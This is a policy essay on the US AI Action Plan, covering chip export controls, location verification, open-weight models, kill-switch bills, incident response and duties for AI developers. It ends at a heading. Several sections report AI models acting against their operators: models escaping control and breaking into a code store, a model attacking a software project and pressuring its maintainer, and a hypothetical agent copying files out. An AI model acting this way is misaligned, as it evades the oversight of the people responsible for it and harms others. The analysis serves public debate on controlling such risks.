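A foreign government can get a dangerous model by training one, which requires thousands of advanced chips, or by stealing a copy of the file that holds an existing model's weights. The plan has provisions against both.

The White House mostly wanted better enforcement of chip export controls. A company in a third country can buy chips legally and then send them on to China without the Commerce Department finding out. The White House asked the department to work with intelligence officials to trace such shipments, and to check on more buyers in high-risk countries, especially where it has no export control officer. It also suggested using tariffs to stop allies from selling China what American companies may not.

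The most novel idea was location verification. Agencies would "explore" using features of the chips themselves to confirm that they are not in a country of concern. One method is to time a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other device has, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a delay of t means that the chip's distance d from the server is at most

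d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is less than 600 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can slow the answer to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. The method has limits, though. A chip that doesn't answer may just be switched off, and a chip in the right place may have a user in the wrong one.

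The White House told the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect themselves against theft by hackers and disloyal employees. It also wanted technical standards to ensure that data centers handling military and intelligence work could withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The standards would not apply to the companies' own data centers, where they train and store their best models.

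### Why safety groups approved

Onni Aarne and a colleague at IAPS wrote the first full report on location verification in 2024, so IAPS was partly praising its own idea. Aarne thought the cautious word "explore" was understandable and could already cover a trial with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in countries where smuggling is likely. But he warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would need more money from Congress to act on what it learned. An anonymous congressional aide quoted by Transformer called the bureau's computer systems "a legitimate national security threat".

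Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, approved of the chip controls and the help against theft, arguing that AI companies can't yet keep China or other rivals from stealing their models and methods. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed the section on chip enforcement among eight of the plan's sections that would make AI safer.

These provisions complement each other because export controls achieve much less if a rival can steal a model it lacks the chips to train. The safety argument for them is that fewer governments and companies would have dangerous models, so fewer would need to be careful. That argument holds only if the remaining developers are careful, which critics of the race with China doubt.

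IAPS also suggested ways to carry out the security provisions. Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to fund research on secure AI hardware and supply chains, and the Pentagon to vet everyone who works on the high-security data centers. Anderson-Samways also wanted to require contractors to train military models in these data centers as well as run them there, because a spy could tamper with a model during training. Christopher Covino wanted the government to share threat information with AI companies, declassify relevant intelligence faster and offer to test the companies' defenses.

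### Exports and open-weight models

The White House also wants to sell what it calls the full AI technology stack, meaning "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies propose packages, the Commerce Department chooses among them, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help arrange the deals. The White House argues that countries that can't get American AI will buy from China and come to depend on it.

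CAIS objected that this policy "forgoes AI nonproliferation". Biden's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have limited access to advanced chips worldwide. It angered allies (CNAS, 2025), and Trump's administration abandoned it in May. CAIS conceded that exports might strengthen America's position, but warned that dangerous capabilities could reach malicious actors unless the importing countries had strong security standards.

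CAIS's phrase is too strong for the plan as a whole, which includes the chip controls that CAIS praised. It fits the export program better. Deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", but the White House didn't explain what these would be. Aarne noted that the program had no direct connection to export controls, though it could develop one. For example, the Commerce Department might issue licenses faster for secure packages going to countries where chips often go missing.

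CAIS worried less about the plan's support for open-weight models than about the language around it. The White House argues that open models let startups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses keep sensitive data in-house, and give academics the weights they need for rigorous experiments. It also hopes that American open models will become global standards. CAIS thought that encouraging companies to release models with dangerous capabilities would be bad policy, but found that the recommended actions don't do this. None of them involves paying or asking companies to publish a frontier model's weights. Most give academics access to computing power, and academics are unlikely to build a frontier model. The others include a better market for renting computing power and help for small businesses that want to use open models.

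*Trump's AI Action Plan*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, found the same actions too weak for the opposite reason. It doubted that American open models could beat Chinese ones without further measures, such as giving at least $100 million to nonprofits that build open models.

The main safety problem with open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. A refusal rate measured on the released version is therefore weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with the model.

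In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts this but still opposes a ban. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave the world using Chinese models. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. American researchers would also develop methods to remove dangerous abilities from a model altogether, and could share these methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

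Hedlin is probably right that a ban on American models alone would achieve little. But the alternative works only if researchers find removal methods that a skilled user can't undo, and Chinese companies adopt them. Until then, another strong American open model would add to the problem, even if some customers switched to it from a worse one.

### The H20 sales

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fit within the American export limits for China. The administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July, as Becher recounted in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Later that month, the White House wrote in the plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". ChinaTalk asked why, in that case, the United States was selling H20s to China.

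The administration answered that Chinese AI companies should build on American technology. If they do, they stay dependent on American chips and software, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers they need in order to improve.

Aarne replied that the sales would mainly help Chinese AI companies win customers worldwide, and would do little to slow Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip designer and manufacturer. Aarne also noted that the plan mainly describes allies building on American technology, and suspected that officials disagreed among themselves. Transformer quoted two further objections. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, thought the sales put one chipmaker's short-term profits ahead of national security. Tao Burga argued that because Nvidia would struggle to make more H20s quickly, more chips for China would mean fewer for Americans.

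Smuggling made the policy look even stranger. The Financial Times had found that smugglers took at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips into China in a few months, while officials were writing the plan. Peter Wildeford of IAPS wrote that this should be "a full red alert" and that the chips included some of Nvidia's newest. The smuggling also supports Aarne's side of the argument, because buyers in China wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could easily replace at home. The controls were evidently holding China back to some degree, and legal sales would weaken that effect.

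The H20 decision contradicted the main reason given for the export controls. It did not violate any of the plan's recommendations, however, because the White House never listed which chips China could buy.

### What China can buy now

Aarne had wondered which chips the administration would approve once the H20s sold out. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 percent going to the government, according to eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. Tom's Hardware puts the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's. Nvidia and its rival AMD had already agreed in August to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licenses, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026).

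The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced a presumption that they would refuse a license with a case-by-case review. The main conditions are:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity they need.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may total at most half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
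- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned organizations can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country.

The first two conditions protect American supply more than they limit China. If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it can send 200,000 to China. The rule also keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, even though American inspectors could presumably visit the Malaysian site more easily.

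China was less eager than the administration expected. Sacks said it was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026), and eNCA cited a report that Chinese officials had asked companies to pause purchases while the government considered making them buy some Chinese chips too. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's reluctance weakens the argument that sales would keep it dependent, since the Chinese government seems to have seen that risk and acted on it. The low exports also mean the policy had done less harm by then than its critics feared. That may change, because The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler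 has pressed staff to approve sales faster.

When the administration dropped Biden's framework in May 2025, it left an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips for their offices and data centers abroad. It moved to close that opening on 31 May 2026, when BIS announced that sellers need a license for any customer with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are going (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that nobody knows how many chips were shipped in the intervening year, and that data centers may keep using those they have.

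Chinese companies could still rent chips under the plan. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* noted in July 2025 that the plan contains no restrictions on cloud services, so a company could legally fill a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips and rent them to almost anyone. Location verification wouldn't prevent this, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

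On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a 132-page rule requiring data centers and chip exporters to check whether companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes own or control their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sellers also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and have 90 days to get them for pending sales. The rule followed reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company some of whose chips may have ended up in China. It is more serious than any chip measure in the plan, but it fits poorly with the policy of selling H200s directly to China.

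### The Chip Security Act

Congress has not yet mandated location verification. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton used the plan's endorsement of location verification to promote the bill. Transformer reported that by the week of the plan's release, a House committee was considering replacing continuous location checks with periodic ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips, but the department could choose the mechanism. The options include signals from the chip, inspections of the buyer's site, and statements by the company. Company statements would be a poor substitute for signals or inspections. In the same plan that endorsed location checks, the White House refused to accept DNA suppliers' own statements as proof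 of screening, and a chip buyer who is hiding smuggling has even more reason to make a false statement.

Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found another weakness. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a buyer might be able to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

In March the chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.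 If Foster's account is right, the remaining objections are about cost and sales.

In mid-November the act was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Federal policy on open-weight models has stayed permissive. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its framework for voluntary testing of new models before release. It exempts American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people who told the American press that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework.

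The exemption looks backwards, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result but can't recall an open one. It would matter only when an open model became dangerous, because the threshold for hacking ability would already exclude weaker models. This undercuts the best defense of the exemption, that American open models aren't yet capable enough to need testing. The margin is also small. Hedlin cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, close to what CAISI found.

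The administration has been less enthusiastic about actively supporting open models. The Energy Department promotes them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative, but Stan reported that open models were missing from a White House list of 15 critical technologies that includes crypto. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

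Xinhua also reports that open models may later have to undergo review if their abilities increase sharply. Such a review would help only if the government noticed the increase before the developer published the weights.

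## The plan's silence on AGI and loss of control

Chip controls, protection against theft and DNA screening guard against people who would misuse AI. The plan doesn't mention the possibility that an AI system might act against its own operators, and several safety groups criticized the omission. Their criticism is mostly right. The omission seems to have done little harm to research, but it left agencies without instructions to test American models for such behavior or prepare for it. Officials now talk about "Super Intelligence" constantly, though they use the term for any kind of AI.

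### The criticism

None of the critics set out a formal argument, but their complaints come to roughly this:

1. The White House didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.
2. Loss of control could happen within the period the plan covers.
3. Agencies would have acted differently if the White House had mentioned it.
4. The White House was therefore wrong to leave it out.

Michael Kleinman of FLI told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to talk explicitly about loss of control. Harlan Stewart of MIRI criticized the plan's lack of urgency, pointing out that David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed it, had himself called AI a "potential successor species".

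Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made the point in terms of national security. They accepted that the United States has compelling reasons to want an advantage over China, but thought the plan's focus on winning played down the possibility that both countries would face a common competitor in AI that nobody controls. They suggested that the two governments agree to preserve features that make today's systems fairly easy to control, such as chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer. A person reading it may notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This seems a sensible subject for an agreement, because fear of a competitor might push a developer to switch if it found that models worked better when they reasoned in a form nobody could read.

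Some of the criticism came from people who like the plan's general approach. James Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, favors rapid growth and would rather deal with AI's harms as they emerge than regulate in advance. But in *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (Pethokoukis, 2025), he called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and worried about machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He put the chance of this at "likely not zero" and wanted the White House to consider ideas such as oversight of data centers, stricter testing and new forms of deterrence between countries.

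Kelly and Martin, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, go further, arguing that the plan adds to the risk from AGI. They see a non-trivial possibility that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and think this is enough to justify precautions now, including global governance of the most advanced research.

### What the text contains

The critics are right that the AI Action Plan does not address AGI or loss of control. The closest it comes is a sentence in the introduction about the need to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and none of its recommended actions gives an agency that general task. The plan also mentions the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in the future, but only as a reason for strong security at military data centers.

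The plan does ask CAISI to look for "malicious behavior" in AI systems, but only in those of America's adversaries. The research on AI control comes closer to addressing loss of control, though the White House justified it as a way to use AI more in defense.

The drafters can't have overlooked the issue. FLI, IST and MIRI had all raised it in their submissions. Even ARI (2025), which wrote mostly about practical matters, had told the White House that the country must ensure powerful systems "stay under human control". Some members of Congress were talking about it too. The week the plan was released, Transformer quoted Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, as saying that by some estimates the "singularity", the point at which AI progress escapes human control, was about 1,000 days away. Peter Wildeford of IAPS noted that a statement by congressional Democrats attacking the plan mentioned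 AGI one more time than the plan did.

### Whether it could happen in time

The plan has no end date, but the White House intended it for "near-term execution". In July 2025 one could reasonably think that loss of control was too remote for such a document, since agencies with tight budgets can't do much about AI systems that nobody has built yet. CSET noted that the plan deals mostly with near-term actions and didn't consider this necessarily a weakness.

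The critics, however, needed to show only a reasonable chance that AI systems would start acting against their operators within a few years, not that AGI was imminent, because a government needs time to prepare. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same week that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

A small version of the problem appeared about a year after the plan. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of some of its models, which then broke into a large store of computer code. The admission prompted Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, as Lieu's office reports in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July, the plan's first anniversary.

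The incident showed that a leading developer's models could act against its wishes and cause trouble for others while agencies were still carrying out the plan. If OpenAI was able to stop its models, though, this was not a full loss of control, and it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

### Whether mentioning it would have helped

It is harder to show that agencies would have acted differently if the plan had discussed these risks. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the plan's drafters were trying to prepare the country for AGI and its risks as well as they could without saying so. He noted that the plan's stated reasons for testing frontier models left out the most important dangers, but he thought that what the government does matters more than the reasons it gives.

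Some evidence supports this view. DARPA's research agenda, written under the plan, calls for closed test environments that would hold even if the AI agent inside had learned goals of its own. The agency didn't need the White House to use the words "loss of control". If the drafters had insisted on those words, they might even have lost the research program, because other officials had to approve the draft and Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

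Dean Ball could confirm what the drafters intended, but in the reaction Mowshowitz quotes, he only thanks the people who worked on the plan. The theory of a hidden purpose therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed.

Even if the guess is right, Ball left the White House within weeks of the release, and an official carrying out the plan two years later can rely only on the written text. This matters most for testing. In March 2025 IAPS had requested tests for whether a model deceives people or can automate AI research. The White House listed cyberattacks and weapons instead, and CAISI's published reports mostly cover those topics. CAISI may run other tests in private, and its small budget would have limited it anyway, but a clear instruction would probably have led to at least some public work on deception and automated AI research.

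### AI incident response

The practical provision closest to loss of control is the section on "AI Incident Response". The White House wants the government to prepare for AI failures so that they do as little damage as possible to critical services and infrastructure. It recommends three actions:

- NIST and CAISI should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards, procedures and equipment cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a team takes to the scene.
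- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) should add AI to its playbooks, the instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. An agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI where appropriate.
- Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials should encourage the responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

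A related section recommends a center where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about threats to AI systems. O'Brien, who had earlier argued that the government needs a "nervous system" for AI threats, welcomed the center.

Safety groups liked the section on incident response. MacKenzie listed federal capacity for incident response among the proposals that ARI had shared with the administration, and the Center for AI Safety included the section in its list of policies that make AI safer. The section also fits Charlie Bullock's general praise for the plan for treating safety and innovation as compatible, since preparing for failures doesn't slow anyone down. Mowshowitz called the actions good first steps but thought they were inadequate even for the problems the White House had in mind. He wanted preparation for a much wider range of serious incidents.

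Christopher Covino of IAPS called the provisions "a strong start" and proposed two additions for incidents that affect several parts of the economy at once. The first was an AI Incident Unified Coordination Group to coordinate the federal response, modeled on the group that federal agencies form to manage a major cyberattack. The second was REACT, the council of experts that IAPS had requested in March. Cara Labrador, also of IAPS, pointed out that the government can't wait months to hire and vet such experts during an emergency. She suggested a reserve of specialists who already have security clearances, and a rule change to let employees of for-profit companies join the government temporarily.

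The plan's provisions would probably not deal well with an AI acting against its operators. Suppose an agent that manages a federal agency's computers starts copying files to outside servers without being told to. Security staff usually look for intruders, so they may be slow to notice an agent that has valid passwords and moves files every day. Once they notice, the revised playbook helps by requiring them to consult people who know about AI. They can disconnect the agent from the agency's network, but restoring the system from a backup would also restore the model that caused the trouble. The same model may be working for thousands of other customers from the developer's data center, and nothing in the plan lets an official make the developer switch it off.

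In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model it was testing had attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A playbook for responding to cyberattacks could help the project remove malicious code, but it wouldn't help anyone find out why the model attacked or decide whether others should stop using the model.

Covino's coordination group would at least make clear which agency was in charge, and REACT could study the model, but neither would have the power to shut it down. Lieu wants his bill to give the federal government "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". In November 2025, CNAS (2025) called the plan an "ambitious foundation" but said the government still needed to build the capacity to manage and contain serious AI incidents. In October 2026, fifteen months after the plan, CAISI and two security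 agencies published voluntary practices that finally address agents that take serious actions without being told to.

### The race narrative

The plan's introduction compares AI to the space race and describes its benefits as "ours to seize, or to lose". The Center for AI Safety found this misleading, or at least underdeveloped, because it implies that a country must dominate AI to benefit from it. General technologies such as electricity and the internet have spread across borders and helped people far from the countries that led their development, and Americans could likewise take a drug discovered by a Chinese AI.

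The center thinks the race is really about the balance of power between the United States and China. It agrees that Chinese dominance of AI development would be worrying, but argues that a race for American dominance creates its own risks and isn't the only alternative. It wants the government to manage the competition as well as speed it up.

The best case for the race starts from the same point about power. A new cyberweapon is useful mainly to a country whose rival doesn't have it, while a new drug helps patients just as much whoever invented it. The White House's claim that the winner will gain military benefits is therefore much stronger than its claim about a golden age. There is also a safety argument for an American lead, since a country that is well ahead has time to delay a model for testing and one that is behind probably doesn't. And if the United States slowed down alone, China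 would have no obvious reason to follow.

These are good reasons to want a lead, but they don't determine how fast to go. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down, and the White House didn't say when it would do so. The case for speed also depends on ignoring loss of control.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points to a country and losing it is worth 0. If both countries are careful, or both rush, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 points on average. If only one rushes, it wins. But if either country rushes, there is also a 10 percent chance of loss of control, in which case neither wins and each loses 100 points. The table shows the average result for the United States.

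| What the two countries do | No chance of losing control | 10 percent chance if anyone rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the US rushes | 10 | −1 |
| Both rush | 5 | −5.5 |
| Only China rushes | 0 | −10 |

Without the risk, the United States does better by rushing, whatever China does. With these numbers, that changes once the risk is above about 4.5 percent. Rushing is then still the better response if China rushes, but if China is careful, the United States should be careful too.

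The numbers are invented, but many others would produce the same pattern. When both sides share a large enough danger, an agreement to be careful can last because neither would gain by breaking it. Each side still has to be able to check that the other is complying, which is a serious obstacle with AI. Guest and O'Brien's shared guardrails make sense in roughly this situation. An official who has read only the plan would consider only the case in the table's first column and conclude that an agreement is pointless.

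This thinking shows in the section on international bodies, where the White House wants American diplomats to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, but doesn't mention safety. Mowshowitz found this strange, since an international standard applies to everyone and is meant to keep countries from undercutting one another. A rule that slowed China and the United States equally would not put either country behind the other.

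### What officials have said since

The administration's language changed in the spring of 2026, mostly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explains that the model was so good at finding ways to hack into software that officials saw it as a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

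In a Fox Business interview broadcast on 15 April, Trump discussed AI and the banking system. Asked whether the government should have safeguards such as a "kill switch", he answered, "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded the next day with *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By May FLI was describing the remark more cautiously, as "some measure of support", and such a short answer is evidence of little more than that.

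FLI was more excited by reports that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the idea "enormously encouraging" and wanted a review process with "real teeth" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he had postponed a similar one for fear of weakening America's technological lead. Under the order, the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage about "new national security considerations", which is close to the plan's language. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that developers' commitments to show the government their models are voluntary and don't require a kill switch.

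In September Trump sounded more confident, saying that people "always have something to stop them". In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) took this as a hint at kill switches. A few days later Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (AP, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*, 2026). Safety groups doubt that people can always stop an advanced AI system, and Trump gave no reason in either remark to think they can.

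The administration later adopted the word "superintelligence", which it had avoided. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, probably including spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave only the old one.

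The new name may make the problem slightly worse, because a federal official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the safety groups' sense now has no separate word for it. The name also shows that the third step of the critics' argument needs some care. Agencies can use the word every day without doing anything about the risk, so the White House would have had to mention the danger itself and assign someone to deal with it.

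Trump may have come closest to doing the former on 4 December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Calls to slow down

Few others joined FLI in March 2025 when it asked the White House for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control. By 2026 some frontier AI companies were calling for milder measures. Anthropic warned in June about self-improving AI and considered a pause, according to a list of statements on FLI's website. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

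In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Trump replied that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). He also argued that more regulation could let China overtake the United States and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. According to AP, Vice President Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

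Vance's suspicion has some basis, since a company near the front keeps its position if everyone slows down together, and rules can be harder on small competitors. But the suspicion is about the companies' motives, and FLI and MIRI were asking for stronger limits long before the companies were. Trump's argument about China is the race argument again. It works as an objection to the United States slowing down alone, but much less well if China also agrees to slow down.

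Other governments had begun to ask for something similar. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence, and a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. FLI welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical measures, above all an immediate limit on companies' use of AI to improve AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

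In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Lieu's bill has a better chance of passing because it has sponsors in both parties and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, has called action on AI a high priority. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Democrats won both chambers in November, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI urged them to pass the bill. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. He has also said there should be a kill switch, so he would have to choose between that position and his veto promise.

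## Transparency and binding duties for AI developers

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking, and let only selected organizations use it to secure their own software. The AI Action Plan did not require this, because none of its recommendations places a safety duty on the developers of frontier models. Three states have since passed laws that do. The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments, and in June 2026 it used export controls.

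### Disclosure, testing, liability and licensing

People who want to regulate AI developers can mean very different things. The Mythos case helps to separate them.

A disclosure rule would have required Anthropic to tell the public or a regulator how it tested the model, what it found and how it planned to prevent harm, but Anthropic could still have released the model the next day. A testing rule would have required someone to check the model for dangerous abilities before release, though a bad result would not necessarily have stopped it.

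Liability applies after harm has occurred. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could have sued Anthropic, and the prospect of such lawsuits would have given the company a reason to be careful. This works fairly well for moderate harms but badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the victims may be unable to show which model the attackers used.

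A licensing rule would have required developers to get the government's permission. Only licensing guarantees that someone outside the company can refuse in advance. It is also the easiest approach to abuse, since an official could delay a harmless model or favor a friendly company.

| Duty | Who decides whether to release a dangerous model | Closest provision in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Federally funded scientists disclose some of the datasets they use with AI |
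| Mandatory testing | The developer, unless the rule sets a pass mark | CAISI tests models if developers agree |
| Liability | The developer, with lawsuits in mind | A review of old cases, to remove theories of liability that burden AI |
| Licensing | The government | None |

The plan aims to limit liability for AI rather than extend it. According to the text in AGORA, the White House recommended a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had opened under President Biden. The review would ensure that none relied on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It would also seek to change or cancel past orders and settlements that imposed such a burden. The plan also recommends that all agencies find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies doing this work would have had trouble proposing new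 safety duties at the same time.

### The condition on ideological bias

The plan's only enforceable condition for frontier developers concerns politics. Under it, federal agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A company can avoid the condition by giving up its federal customers, but few would want to.

The executive order on "woke AI" turned this into two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order allows exceptions for national-security systems.

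The Center for AI Safety thought that a policy to promote objectivity in AI "could be great", but that officials could use the plan's version to promote their own ideology. It objected to a related recommendation that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It also quoted congressional Democrats, who argued that the administration's fixation on "anti-woke" inputs is "definitionally not neutral".

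Zvi Mowshowitz also worried at first that the plan's wording might repeat what the Biden administration had done, only in reverse, and he doubted that any model could satisfy both parties' ideas of neutrality. The order reassured him because it covers only what the government buys and mostly forbids bias instead of demanding a particular kind of fairness. He didn't expect it to change which models agencies bought.

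He also noted that models trained on internet data tend to lean slightly left of center without anyone intending it. A ban on deliberate bias would not change this, and officials who wanted a different result would have to ask developers for the kind of adjustment the order forbids.

The word "truthful" could still be interpreted too broadly. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the core language reasonable but said it would be "a major overreach" to extend truthfulness to what a model says about transgender people. Mowshowitz's assessment seems more accurate for the order as written, while the center's applies if an administration wants to interpret the order broadly.

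### What the critics wanted

Transformer pointed out that better evaluations are useful only if companies run them, and that companies were "still under no obligation" to do so. CAISI could design an excellent test for hacking ability, but a developer in a hurry could skip it or keep the result secret. Even a careful company might do that after falling behind its competitors.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) noted the plan's "hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". In the statement that MacKenzie published, he also argued that America needs public trust to lead in AI, and that safeguards are essential for that trust. This is a clever argument to make to an administration that wants to win the AI race, but the evidence for it is mixed, since people and businesses have adopted AI very quickly without many rules.

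Oscar Delaney made a more specific criticism on the IAPS page, arguing that transparency may be critical for dealing with the risks of models that American companies use internally and haven't released. A company may have a model for months before selling it, and its staff can use it in the meantime, perhaps to help build the next one. A spy could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against the company's wishes, and few people outside would know that it existed. Rules that apply only on release don't address these risks. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos didn't remove them either, because the company still has the model.

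Delaney called for legal protection for whistleblowers. At the time, Congress was considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would create protected channels for reporting imminent AI risks. An engineer who discovers that managers have ignored alarming test results may now have to choose between staying silent and losing their job. Legal protection would let the engineer go to an official instead. It would add little burden, since it requires no inspections or company reports.

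Whistleblower protection works best alongside other duties. It depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to risk a career over it, and the official who gets the report needs some power to act. If no law requires a company to heed its own tests, the managers in this example may have done nothing illegal.

Some developers also wanted rules. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic praised the plan in detail and then called for transparency standards. A company that already publishes its safety practices would lose little if its competitors had to do the same.

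### The case against new rules

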